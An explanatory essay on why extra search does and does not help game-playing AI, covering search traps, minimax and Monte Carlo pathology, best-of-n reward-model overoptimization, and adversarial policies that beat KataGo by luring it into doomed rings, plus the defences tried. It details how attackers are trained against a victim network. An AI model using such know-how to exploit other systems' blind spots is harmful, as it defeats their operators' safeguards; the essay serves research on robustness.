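Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, prove that a search of this kind can fail without a biased policy network. Their test case is a chain of D choices between stopping and going on. Stopping at the first choice pays 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second pays 1 − 2/D, and so on down to zero at the last. Going on every time pays 1, the best possible result. The search therefore gets a slightly worse result each time it looks one step further, until the very end. Even with equal probabilities for both moves, the AlphaZero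 rule needs at least

2^(2^⌊D − 1 − 2·log₂(cD)⌋)

passes to reach the best result, where c is the exploration constant times the probability of one half. With 20 choices and c = 2, the formula gives 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ passes (the paper prints a still larger number for this case). Yet a program could try every possible sequence of 20 choices in about a million passes.

Orseau and Munos point out that the proof assumes the search keeps returning to games it has already finished. A program that crossed off finished lines would escape the bound in this example, so they suggest a version of the tree in which no line finishes. The result also covers only the worst case, but real games do contain wins that start with a move that looks bad. Berliner's thesis includes one by a former world chess champion that begins with a queen sacrifice and takes 19 plies to reach checkmate.

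### Traps that sampling misses

In 2010, the standard form of MCTS was UCT, which has no policy network and usually scores a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game. The first program to play at master level on a small Go board used UCT, but the method did poorly at chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, looked for the reason in positions they call search traps. If a player makes a move that lets the opponent force a win, the resulting position is a trap, and its level measures how long the forced win takes. A minimax search of depth k + 1 always finds a level-k trap if it starts from the position before the mistake.

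They first measured how common shallow traps are by checking the positions after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies in 200 grandmaster games and 200 games in which a computer had chosen a third of the moves at random. After 47 plies, the player to move faced a shallow trap in about 12 percent of the grandmaster games and up to 15 percent of the others.

The researchers then gave UCT as many positions to examine as minimax needs to find the trap. The table shows UCT's estimates on four boards, one for each level, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. The trap move's value should be close to −1 in every row.

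| Level of the trap | Move UCT rated best | Move minimax rated best | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move last each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the margin was at most 0.01, so it could hardly distinguish a good move from one that loses by force.

One possible reason is that UCT had visited the trap too rarely. To test this, the team started UCT inside the trap, so that every pass went through it, and allowed up to ten times as many positions as minimax needs. At level 3 the estimate soon fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7 it generally stayed above −0.15, although some runs at level 7 found the win after about five times minimax's effort. UCT spent nearly 70 percent of its time searching deeper than the forced win in the level-5 trap, and nearly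 95 percent in the level-7 trap, where it went as deep as 20 plies.

These searches went deep enough to reach the loss and still missed it. UCT scores a position by the average result of the lines below it. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging cancels scattered errors in AlphaZero, but it also dilutes a single refutation. If the opponent has one winning reply and thirty harmless ones, the winning reply barely moves the average until the search has concentrated its visits there.

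A follow-up, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012), tested whether better evaluations would help by replacing the random games with the evaluation from GNU Chess, an established chess program. This made UCT much stronger, but with 50,000 passes per move it only matched a two-ply minimax search that used the same evaluation. In artificial game trees with a planted winning strategy, the time UCT needed to find it grew exponentially with the depth of the critical choices.

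The same paper extends the idea to soft traps, where the opponent can force a large advantage but not an immediate win. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, the researchers found at least one position where eight-ply and two-ply searches gave significantly different values for the best move.

These experiments used no neural network. AlphaZero later played chess at a superhuman level using MCTS guided by a network, so a good enough network evidently steers the search past most chess traps, and UCT's failure rates do not carry over to modern programs. Ramanujan and colleagues also thought shallow traps were unlikely in Go, because the game is decided by territory over the whole board and does not end abruptly. That is true of traps as strictly defined, but KataGo's ring fits the description of a soft trap, since one missed defensive move lets the opponent force a decisive gain. Exhaustive minimax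 search, the remedy that works in chess, is impractical in Go because there are about 200 legal moves in each position, and searching a billion positions does not quite cover four plies.

### Single positions instead of win rates

Better judgement of rings is one possible reason KataGo loses less often to the cyclic adversary when it searches more. More search also makes the adversary's model of KataGo less accurate and KataGo a less familiar opponent, and it may lead KataGo to form fewer rings. In an appendix on the role of search, Wang and colleagues found that the inaccurate model matters, since an older version of the adversary did better when it simulated KataGo's search in full, winning all its games. They compare a KataGo that forms fewer rings to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if that person is bad at judging which ones are poisonous.

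To remove some of these effects, the researchers used positions from games that KataGo had already lost. In such a position the ring already exists and the adversary has nothing left to plan, so only the length of KataGo's search changes. The team's Go expert chose ten games that KataGo had played with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. The researchers then had KataGo search these positions again with up to 500,000 visits and recorded its top-ranked move. They later repeated the test on six more positions, in which KataGo's decisive mistake came only three moves before the capture.

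| Visits | Ten positions: correct | Ten positions: inconclusive | Ten positions: wrong | Six positions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Search therefore improves KataGo's judgement at a number of visits that Wang and colleagues consider well within practical reach. The improvement isn't perfectly steady. In one of the ten positions, KataGo found a correct move at 50,000 visits, chose an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to a correct one at 250,000. KataGo still failed on the one unsolved position among the six at a million visits, but solved it at 2.5 million.

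An inconclusive move is typically a strong threat that the opponent must answer immediately but that doesn't change the outcome. Like the pawn sacrifices in Berliner's example, it delays the decision. The expert avoided positions with many such moves because they would have made the results hard to interpret. The ten positions therefore have fewer of these moves than a typical game, which may make them easier for the search.

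The ten positions also came from a partly trained adversary, which had practised only against KataGo with up to 256 visits, whereas the final version practised against up to 131,072. For a harder test, the researchers randomly chose five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. In each game, they again found the last position it could still have won and gave it a billion visits, roughly a hundred times as many as programs use in typical computer tournaments. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

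In the first test, giving KataGo about 300 times its original search corrected eight of ten mistakes, while a thousandfold increase in the second corrected none of five. If both sets of positions were equally hard, a split this uneven would occur less than one percent of the time. However, the sets differ in several ways, including how the researchers chose them and how much search KataGo had used when it made the mistakes.

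### Traps that move further away

One explanation for the difference is that the adversary learned to set traps whose consequences come later. Wang and colleagues tested this by counting the moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture of its ring. They sampled 25 games that the adversary won against KataGo at low search and 25 that the final adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits, replacing one game because its position was unusually complicated. In each game, they started counting from the last move at which KataGo could have won. They assumed that the adversary would capture as quickly as possible, but they included any delaying moves that KataGo actually played, because these may have affected its search.

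The average distance was 6.36 moves in the low-search games (standard deviation 2.87) and 8.36 in the high-search games (standard deviation 2.69). The difference of 2 moves is statistically significant (p = 0.0143), but with 25 games in each group its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. Six of the low-search games, those in the last column of the table above, had a distance of only three moves, while none of the high-search games had a distance below five. The expert also found the high-search positions more complex, with more plausible moves. The search spends visits on each plausible move, even a bad one, which leaves fewer for the critical line.

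Two things could produce this difference. The adversary may have learned to prefer deeper traps when it trained against stronger search. The sample also contains only games that the adversary won, so it leaves out the many shallow traps that KataGo will have escaped with ten million visits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect but argue that it cannot be large, because the adversary still won 76.7 percent of its games. A rough calculation suggests that it could matter more than they allow. If the distances follow a bell curve like the one in the low-search games, selection would raise the average most if KataGo escaped from exactly the shallowest 23 percent of traps. The average among the remaining games would then rise by a little over one move, which is about half of the difference.

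The rest fits the adversary's training, which gave no reward for a trap that KataGo could detect at its current number of visits. Each increase in KataGo's search during training therefore favoured traps that took longer to close. Friedel did the same thing by hand in 1983 when he moved his king one square away from the knight. The adversary has to learn to set deeper traps only once, during training, but KataGo has to search further on every move of every game, because nothing in the position indicates which move matters.

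## When looking further ahead makes a choice worse

A search can also go wrong with the positions it does reach. It scores each one with an imperfect evaluation and favours those with the highest scores. Some of these positions are good and others are overrated, and the program can't tell which from the score alone. The more positions it compares, the more chances it has to find an overrated one. Depending on the pattern of errors, this can make the program merely overconfident or lead it to a worse choice than it would have made with less computation.

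### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

Suppose a program compares n equally good moves, and its estimate of each is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. If the program picks the move with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high by an average of 1.54s when n is 10, 2.51s when n is 100 and 3.24s when n is 1,000. This is called selection bias. It occurs even though each estimate is right on average, because the program picks the move whose noise is highest.

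When the moves are equal, the bias does no harm beyond overconfidence. It does surprisingly little harm when they differ, as long as the noise is equally large for every option. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for options whose true values also follow a bell curve. An option that scores x above the average is, on average, better than the average option by

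x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var(X) is the variance of the true values and Var(Z) is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. A higher score still means a better option on average, so comparing more options keeps improving the choice, though by less than the scores suggest.

This changes when the noise is larger for bad options than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a learned scorer that picks one of many answers to a problem with a checkable solution. The pick is correct only if the highest-scoring correct answer scores above every incorrect one. If the scores follow bell curves and those of the incorrect answers vary widely enough, generating more answers can make a correct pick less likely.

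In an invented example, correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The table gives the average highest score in each group.

| Answers of each kind | Highest score, correct answers | Highest score, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 3.51 | 3.76 |
| 1,000 | 4.24 | 4.86 |

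Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the scorer ranks the correct one higher about 71 percent of the time. With a thousand of each, the highest-scoring answer is usually incorrect, even though correct answers still score higher on average.

Averaging reduces selection bias as long as the errors are independent. Replacing each score with the mean of 100 evaluations cuts the bias for 100 equal moves from 2.51s to about 0.25s. Averaging does not remove errors shared by all positions of one type, such as KataGo's misjudgement of rings. Such an error makes the choice worse when only some moves lead to positions of that type, but leaves it unchanged when every move does, because it then raises all the scores equally.

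Suppose one option in a thousand is bad but of a type that the evaluator rates above all others. A program that compares ten options has a 1 percent chance of finding and choosing one of these. With 1,000 options the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is close to 100 percent.

### Minimax pathology

Minimax search takes the highest score at each of the program's turns and the lowest at each of the opponent's. Chess programmers had long observed that their programs played better when they searched deeper. Around 1980 Don Beal and Dana Nau tried to explain this mathematically, but in their models deeper search led to worse decisions, a result that became known as minimax pathology.

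*Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) describes Beal's model, in which every position is either won or lost. The evaluation mistakes one for the other with a fixed probability that is the same at every depth, and its errors are independent from position to position. With two moves per position and an error rate of 10 percent, we can work out what happens when the program looks one move further.

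A position is lost for the player to move if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The search evaluates it as lost only if it judges both of those positions correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. It therefore misjudges a lost position 19 percent of the time. If exactly one move wins, the search misses the win only when it misjudges the winning move and judges the losing one correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of the time. If it misjudges both, it still evaluates the position as won, but for the wrong reason. One extra step therefore nearly doubles the original 10 percent error rate for lost positions and barely lowers it for won positions with a single winning move.

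Now repeat the step, assuming that every won position has exactly one winning move. If the error rates at one level are a for lost positions and w for won ones, the rates one level further up are

a′ = 1 − (1 − w)² and w′ = a(1 − w)

A program that compares a winning move with a losing one, and tosses a coin when they get the same score, chooses correctly with probability 1 − (a + w)/2.

| Depth of search | Error on lost positions | Error on won positions | Chance of choosing the winning move |
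|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 86% |
| 3 | 17% | 17% | 83% |
| 5 | 26% | 27% | 73% |
| 7 | 35% | 38% | 64% |
| 9 | 39% | 48% | 57% |

The error rates apply to the two positions the program compares. Its chance of choosing the winning move falls towards 50 percent, the same as choosing at random.

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proves that this happens in a much larger family of games. In its trees, every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones, and the evaluation can return any of a fixed set of numbers, with independent errors. For almost every pattern of errors, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the chance of a correct choice approaches m/(m + n) as the search deepens, which is again the chance when choosing at random. This is because a deeper search is more likely to give all the moves the same score. The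 result holds only if the search stops before the end of the game, where it could read off the true outcome.

Independent errors therefore make the program's scores useless in these games, but they do not bias it towards the losing move. A shared error that favours one kind of bad move can make the program do worse than chance.

### Why chess programs escape

The pathology depends on assumptions that do not hold in real games. In chess, a position and the one that follows it usually have much in common, so their true values do too. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compares two games that differ only in whether related positions tend to have similar values. Both use a board of squares with the values 1 and −1. The first player cuts the board vertically into b equal strips and keeps one, the second player cuts the remainder horizontally into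 b equal strips and keeps one, and so on until a single square decides the game. In P-games, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl invented, the squares get their values at random. In N-games, each move in the game tree carries a random 1 or −1, and the sum along the path to a square decides its value, so squares that share most of their path tend to have the same value.

Nau played out 3,200 random boards for each setting and counted how often minimax preferred a winning move to a losing one. The table gives the results for games of seven moves with five choices per move.

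| Moves searched | Correct in P-games | Correct in N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In the P-games, each additional move of search made the choice a little worse until the search came within one move of the end, where the evaluation was exact. With only two choices per move, however, accuracy rose with deeper search, from 76.2 percent at one move to 81.1 percent at five. The number of choices matters because each extra choice makes the search more likely to reach a position that the evaluation misjudges.

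A second explanation is that the evaluation improves towards the end of the game. Nau reports Pearl's result that, in a class of games like these, the error would have to fall steeply, by more than half with each extra level of search, to prevent the pathology. Pearl also found that the pathology disappears if some lines of play end early, because the search then combines exact results with its estimates.

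Kaindl (1988), in *Minimaxing Theory and Practice*, doubts that either of Pearl's findings explains why deeper search helps in chess. The evaluations in chess programs don't become more accurate as the game goes on, and finished games usually make up less than 0.1 percent of the positions in a search. Kaindl instead attributes the benefit to the dependence between positions. Most of the moves a chess program examines are bad, so most of the positions at the end of its search are overwhelmingly good for one side, and one more mistake would not change that. He reports an experiment with the program Belle in which each additional ply was worth about 250 Elo points and the eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version 16½ to 3½.

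Luštrek found that the pathology can vanish even without dependence. He kept Beal's model but replaced wins and losses with real numbers, and the errors with noise of a fixed size. Near the root of the tree, positions are close to even, so a small error can turn a win into a loss. Deeper positions are more often clearly won or lost, so the same error seldom matters. Taking the maximum of two noisy values can also reduce the error, because when the better move's score is too low, the other move's score sometimes makes up for it. The pathology comes back if the evaluation has only a few possible values, because repeated minimaxing removes the highest and lowest until two are left, as in Beal's model.

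Pearl and Kaindl explain the absence of pathology in chess differently. Pearl held that minimax still amplifies errors in real games but that other processes mask the damage. Kaindl replies that the theory's independence assumption is unrealistic in chess, and therefore so is the pathology. Both agree that deeper search improves play overall. Kaindl also notes that evaluation errors depend on the arrangement of the pieces as much as the true values do. This matters for adversarial attacks because the similarity between neighbouring positions, which protects a search from scattered errors, can also produce shared errors that a deeper search does not remove.

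Pathology does occur in real games, though only in some positions. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, tested two chess endgames, modified versions of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. In all three they found situations where looking further ahead led to worse choices, and they concluded that this was more common than researchers had thought. In their simulations, the main causes appeared to be many choices per move, little similarity between neighbouring positions and a coarse evaluation. Luštrek also observed pathology in programs that find paths on the maps of commercial computer games, where it was common but not very strong.

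### More passes in Monte Carlo tree search

These results concern minimax, while KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which averages scores instead of taking the best one at every level. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether averaging avoids the problem. They studied UCT, the form of MCTS without a policy network, on artificial games with an adjustable "critical rate" γ. In a position that the player to move can win, one move is certain to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, so every move keeps the win at γ = 0 and only one does at γ = 1.

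To see which rates are realistic, they measured chess positions with the engine Stockfish, using deep searches to approximate the true results. In about 40 to 50 percent of the positions, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed the result. Later in the game, the rates clustered near 0 and near 1. Unforgiving stretches of play are therefore common in chess, although in the artificial games the rate stays constant throughout.

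Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 passes. To make the evaluations realistic, they drew them from the scores Stockfish gives won and lost chess positions without searching. They divided the accuracy after a given number of passes by the accuracy after ten passes, so a ratio below 1 means that extra search reduced accuracy. At γ = 1, the ratio fell below 1 regardless of the number of moves per position, the amount of exploration or how they built the evaluation. At γ = 0.9, it fell below 1 mainly when positions had many moves and the search spread its visits evenly. At γ = 0.5, the effect was almost absent.

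They also prove that the pathology can occur at γ = 1 even if the evaluation is perfect. A small example shows how. Suppose each position has two moves, and compare the positions that follow a winning move with those that follow a losing one. One move later, the player has a won game in 100 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. After another move the shares are 50 and 25 percent, and after a third they are 75 and 62.5 percent. The gap halves with every move while the number of positions doubles. If the search covers the tree evenly to ten moves beyond the choice, the average results of the two moves differ by only about half a percentage point. UCT can then hardly distinguish them, although it has evaluated every position correctly.

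The proof requires a search that explores almost without regard to results. The condition on UCT's exploration constant is

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

where N is the number of positions the search examines. For a search of 100 positions c must be at least about 330, and for 10,000 positions about 233,000. Nobody would choose such values for practical play. In the experiments, however, the pathology appeared at much smaller constants, so the proof probably understates how easily it arises.

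The most relevant difference in KataGo's search is that its policy network concentrates visits on a few moves instead of spreading them evenly over the tree. As the visits concentrate, the average value moves closer to the value of the best line. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test a search with a policy network, and they leave open whether the pathology occurs in real domains. They recommend that anyone using MCTS plot the search's decision accuracy against its budget before relying on it.

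### Picking the best of n answers

A language model can search without a tree by using best-of-n sampling. It writes n answers to the same question, a second network scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer is usually a reward model, trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Best-of-n sampling uses more inference-time compute as n grows, and it relies on the scorer just as tree search relies on its value network.

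Gao and colleagues measured what happens as n grows. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of pairs of answers, and used these to select among answers from a GPT-3 model. The smaller model's score kept rising with n. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, along the curve

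R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain over a single random answer, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The variable d measures how far selection has moved the system from its ordinary answers. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

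The curve's slope is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the gain returns to zero and the selected answers are no better than random ones. The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of log n. The following figures assume a scorer whose peak falls at n = 100.

| Answers compared | d | Gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 100% |
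| 1,000 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 56% |
| about 5 million | 3.80 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the achievable quality, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Independent, normally distributed errors would only have slowed the rise in gold reward. Because the gold reward declined instead, the reward models must have had errors of another kind, which the experiment does not identify.

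Later work still finds a peak and describes it in more detail. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and models the highest quality that selection can reach as a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent, so each further improvement needs far more data than the last. It also shows that gold scores often do not follow a bell curve, particularly at the extremes, where selection among many answers operates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model. Those methods optimise during training, so the result bears only indirectly on extra computation at the moment of decision.

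With some scorers, results improve steadily as n grows instead of peaking. This is one of four kinds of behaviour that *Tail Competition* distinguishes. A perfect checker, such as a program that tests whether a proof is valid, never scores a wrong answer above a right one, so considering more answers can't make the choice worse.

### Amplification or incomplete correction in Go

KataGo's value network has the sort of error that could make deeper search choose worse moves. It overrates a whole class of positions, those with a doomed ring, and the search relies on it to compare millions of positions. But the adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, from 100 percent without search to 72 percent at ten million visits, and doesn't rise at any point in between. Overall, then, search partly corrects the error rather than amplifying it.

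A program can lose after a long search because search amplified an error or because search failed to correct one that its networks had already made. The difference shows in p(N), the share of a fixed set of positions in which the program chooses a losing move after N visits. If p(N) rises over some range of N, search is amplifying the error there. If p(N) stays level, or falls without reaching zero, search is failing to correct the error. The second case includes most positions in which KataGo searches for ten million visits and still ignores the threat to its ring, since its policy network would usually have ignored the threat as well.

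Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's predictions at 4,096 visits with the actual results of its games. In games that the adversary won, the predictions were much less accurate than in ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The 4,096 visits therefore did not repair the evaluation, which is a further sign that the search inherits the error. Finding out whether the search made the evaluation worse would require the same measurement for the value network alone.

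Win rates are also too coarse to show whether search makes some choices worse. The adversary already wins every game when the victim doesn't search, so adding a little search cannot lower the victim's win rate. At higher visit counts, search could amplify errors in some positions while correcting them in many more, much as Pearl suggested for chess. The experiments that reran KataGo's search on frozen positions cannot settle this either. Wang and colleagues chose those positions because KataGo had made a losing move in them, so extra search could only leave the result unchanged or improve it.

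To show amplification, researchers would need positions where KataGo plays the saving move with little or no search. If it switched to a losing move at higher visit counts, and did so repeatedly across random seeds, search would have caused the mistake. Researchers could also count how many rings KataGo forms at each search budget against an opponent whose play does not change. Search favors highly rated positions, so if the value network overrates rings, more search might lead KataGo to form more of them. This would resemble a reward model picking an answer for its flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer search may instead lead KataGo to form fewer rings.

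In these experiments, the closest case to amplification is the adversary's search. Giving it more than 600 visits may lower the adversary's win rate because the search relies on an inaccurate model of KataGo. The evidence for a decline is weak, since each setting has only about 150 games.

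## How much extra search helps Go networks trained against the attack

The KataGo network that lost to the cyclic adversary dates from June 2022, before anyone had trained KataGo on the attack. If its search failed because the networks misjudge rings, the same amount of search should find the defence once training corrects the misjudgement. Tseng and colleagues tested this on networks that KataGo's developers had since trained against the attack, and on two defences of their own. They trained new attackers against each network and measured how often the network still lost as they gave it more visits.

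### Measuring what search adds

A policy's inference-compute robustness against a given opponent is the rate at which its win rate rises as it gets more compute per move. When there are many possible opponents, its robustness is the slowest of these rates.

Tseng and colleagues judge whether a rate is fast or slow by comparing it with a baseline, which is the rate when the network plays a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed. Extra search wins games against the copy by improving ordinary play. The copy is one of the possible opponents, so the slowest rate cannot be higher than the baseline. If the network's win rate rises much more slowly against an adversary than against the copy, search helps less with the weakness than with the rest of the network's play.

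The Elo scale makes these rates easier to compare. On this scale, a lead of D points means odds of winning of 10^(D/400) to 1. If the attacker's win rate falls from q₁ to q₂ as the victim goes from N₁ to N₂ visits, the victim gains

400 · log₁₀[ (q₁ / (1 − q₁)) / (q₂ / (1 − q₂)) ] / log₂(N₂ / N₁)

The benefit of extra search to a network trained against the attack can be measured in Elo points gained per doubling of its search. For example, if the attacker wins 65 percent of games when the network uses 4,096 visits and 27 percent when it uses 65,536, the attacker's odds of winning fall by a factor of about five. That is a gain of 280 Elo points for the network over four doublings, or 70 per doubling.

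In ordinary play, doubling the visits adds more rating points. Wang and colleagues put KataGo's 2022 network at about 4,500 points with 512 visits, and Tseng and colleagues put it at about 5,120 with 4,096, or roughly 200 points per doubling. KataGo's volunteer-run training site gives 150 to 250 points for each doubling of speed. The gain shrinks at high visit counts, and one of the networks described below gained only about 110 points between 32,768 and 65,536 visits. Even at 100 points per doubling, a network would lose only about 9 percent of its games against a copy with one-sixteenth of the visits.

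### Three defences and their attackers

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack is already under way. The share rose from 0.08 percent to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other arrangements of the ring. This was enough to stop the original adversary. Against the May 2023 network, it won about 6 percent of its games when KataGo played without search and none of 50 when KataGo used 32 visits.

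Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks. Afterward, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games (17.5 percent) at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but set them up slightly differently.

The December 2023 network had received over three times as much training on such positions, but a new adversary developed from the previous one still won 65 percent of its games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this adversary's games to the training data, and by May 2024 the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then developed another adversary, which lures KataGo into a larger, oblong ring. It won 75 percent of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits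 and 56 percent at 65,536.

This last adversary also won 35 percent of games against the older December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained specifically to beat that network won 27 percent. A network's measured win rate therefore depends on the strength of the attackers tried so far.

In a second defence, the researchers started from the June 2022 network, trained the victim against a frozen adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. The victim played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. In each round it quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the current adversary at 256 visits, but it rarely won all of them. The final victim beat all the earlier adversaries. After one more round of training, the adversary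 won 59 percent of its games against this victim at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

The attacks from successive rounds look much alike to a person, differing mainly in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the attacker's small group inside it. An amateur can defend almost every time, usually by capturing the inside group first, and someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the others. But what the network learned from one version carried over poorly to the next, even after nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a substantially better result. None of the defended networks is human-robust.

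The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer because Wu's double-counting explanation applies to convolutional networks, which pass information from point to point. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and every patch exchanges information with every other patch in each layer. The researchers trained one from scratch by self-play and rated it close to the best human players at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

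At 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78 percent of its games to an adversary that had trained against it. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, still won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. These results make it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. The test is less conclusive about transformers in general, since this one had only 16 layers and less than 2 percent of the training computation of the May 2024 network. The researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better, but they doubt that a few more layers would help, because this one also lost to its adversary on 13-by-13 boards, where information doesn't have to travel as far.

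### A better start, but no faster improvement

The table shows how much the other networks gained from search against their attackers. The last column applies the formula above to the reported win rates, rounded to the nearest five points.

| KataGo network | Attacker's win rate with less search | Attacker's win rate with more search | Elo gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defences | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10,000,000 | 40 |
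| May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 55 |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 35 |
| After nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |

In every row, the victim gains less from doubling its search than the 100 or more points it would gain in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues reach the same conclusion by plotting the win rates against the baseline. As the defended networks search more, their strongest attackers keep winning more often than the fixed copies do, so none of these networks has strong inference-compute robustness.

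The individual figures are rough. The attacker played only 40 games against the May 2023 network at 100,000 visits, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 percent, and the gain anywhere from about 20 to 90 points. The attackers also differ from row to row, so the difference between a gain of 35 points and one of 70 may be due more to the attacker than to the network. The table does not show that training against the attack makes each doubling of search consistently more useful.

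Training did make the networks more robust at a given amount of search. The May 2024 network lost 75 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, about as many as the June 2022 network lost at ten million. Against the best attacker known for each, training therefore helped as much as a roughly 2,400-fold increase in search. If the May 2024 network kept gaining at the rate in the table, lowering the attacker's win rate from 56 to 5 percent by search alone would take about 15 more doublings, to about two billion visits per move.

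### Attacks that stop working

Other attacks on the defended networks fail once the victim searches a little more. To find attacks unlike the cyclic one, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to capture rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. This produced what they call the gift attack.

In the gift attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two of KataGo's stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which Go's superko rule forbids. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids. At 512 visits, the attack won 91 percent of its games, but its win rate falls sharply beyond 1,024 visits.

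Training the same early adversary against the nine-round network produced an attack that does use a ring. It relies on bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap one point wide. If the opponent plays at one of the two points between the pairs, the player can always connect at the other, so the shape is normally strong. The attacker gets the victim to build a large ring that includes several of these joints, surrounds it, and threatens to cut one of them. The victim connects the joint, and the attacker captures the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the attacker had left exposed.

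This attacker won 81 percent of its games when the victim used 512 visits per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. By the formula above, the victim gained about 270 Elo points per doubling of visits, more than it would in ordinary play. The win rate of a separate attack on the same network, which begins by passing for several moves, fell from 91 to 5 percent over the same range.

These attackers search 600 positions per move, slightly more than a victim with 512 visits, so they might have won by looking further ahead. To check this, the researchers kept the victim at 512 visits and reduced the attackers' search. Without search, the attackers still won 13 to 29 percent of their games, and with 64 visits they won 55 to 91 percent. Most of their advantage therefore came from strategies they had learned in training.

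### Why some weaknesses give way to search

The gift attack decides the game against KataGo within a small, fixed number of moves, so a moderate search can reach the loss. The attack also works only if KataGo's search rates the gift highly enough to play it but uses too few visits on what follows to find the loss. These requirements conflict because KataGo will probably play elsewhere if there are valuable moves there, and if there are none, its search will predict that the attacker accepts the gift and will examine the consequences.

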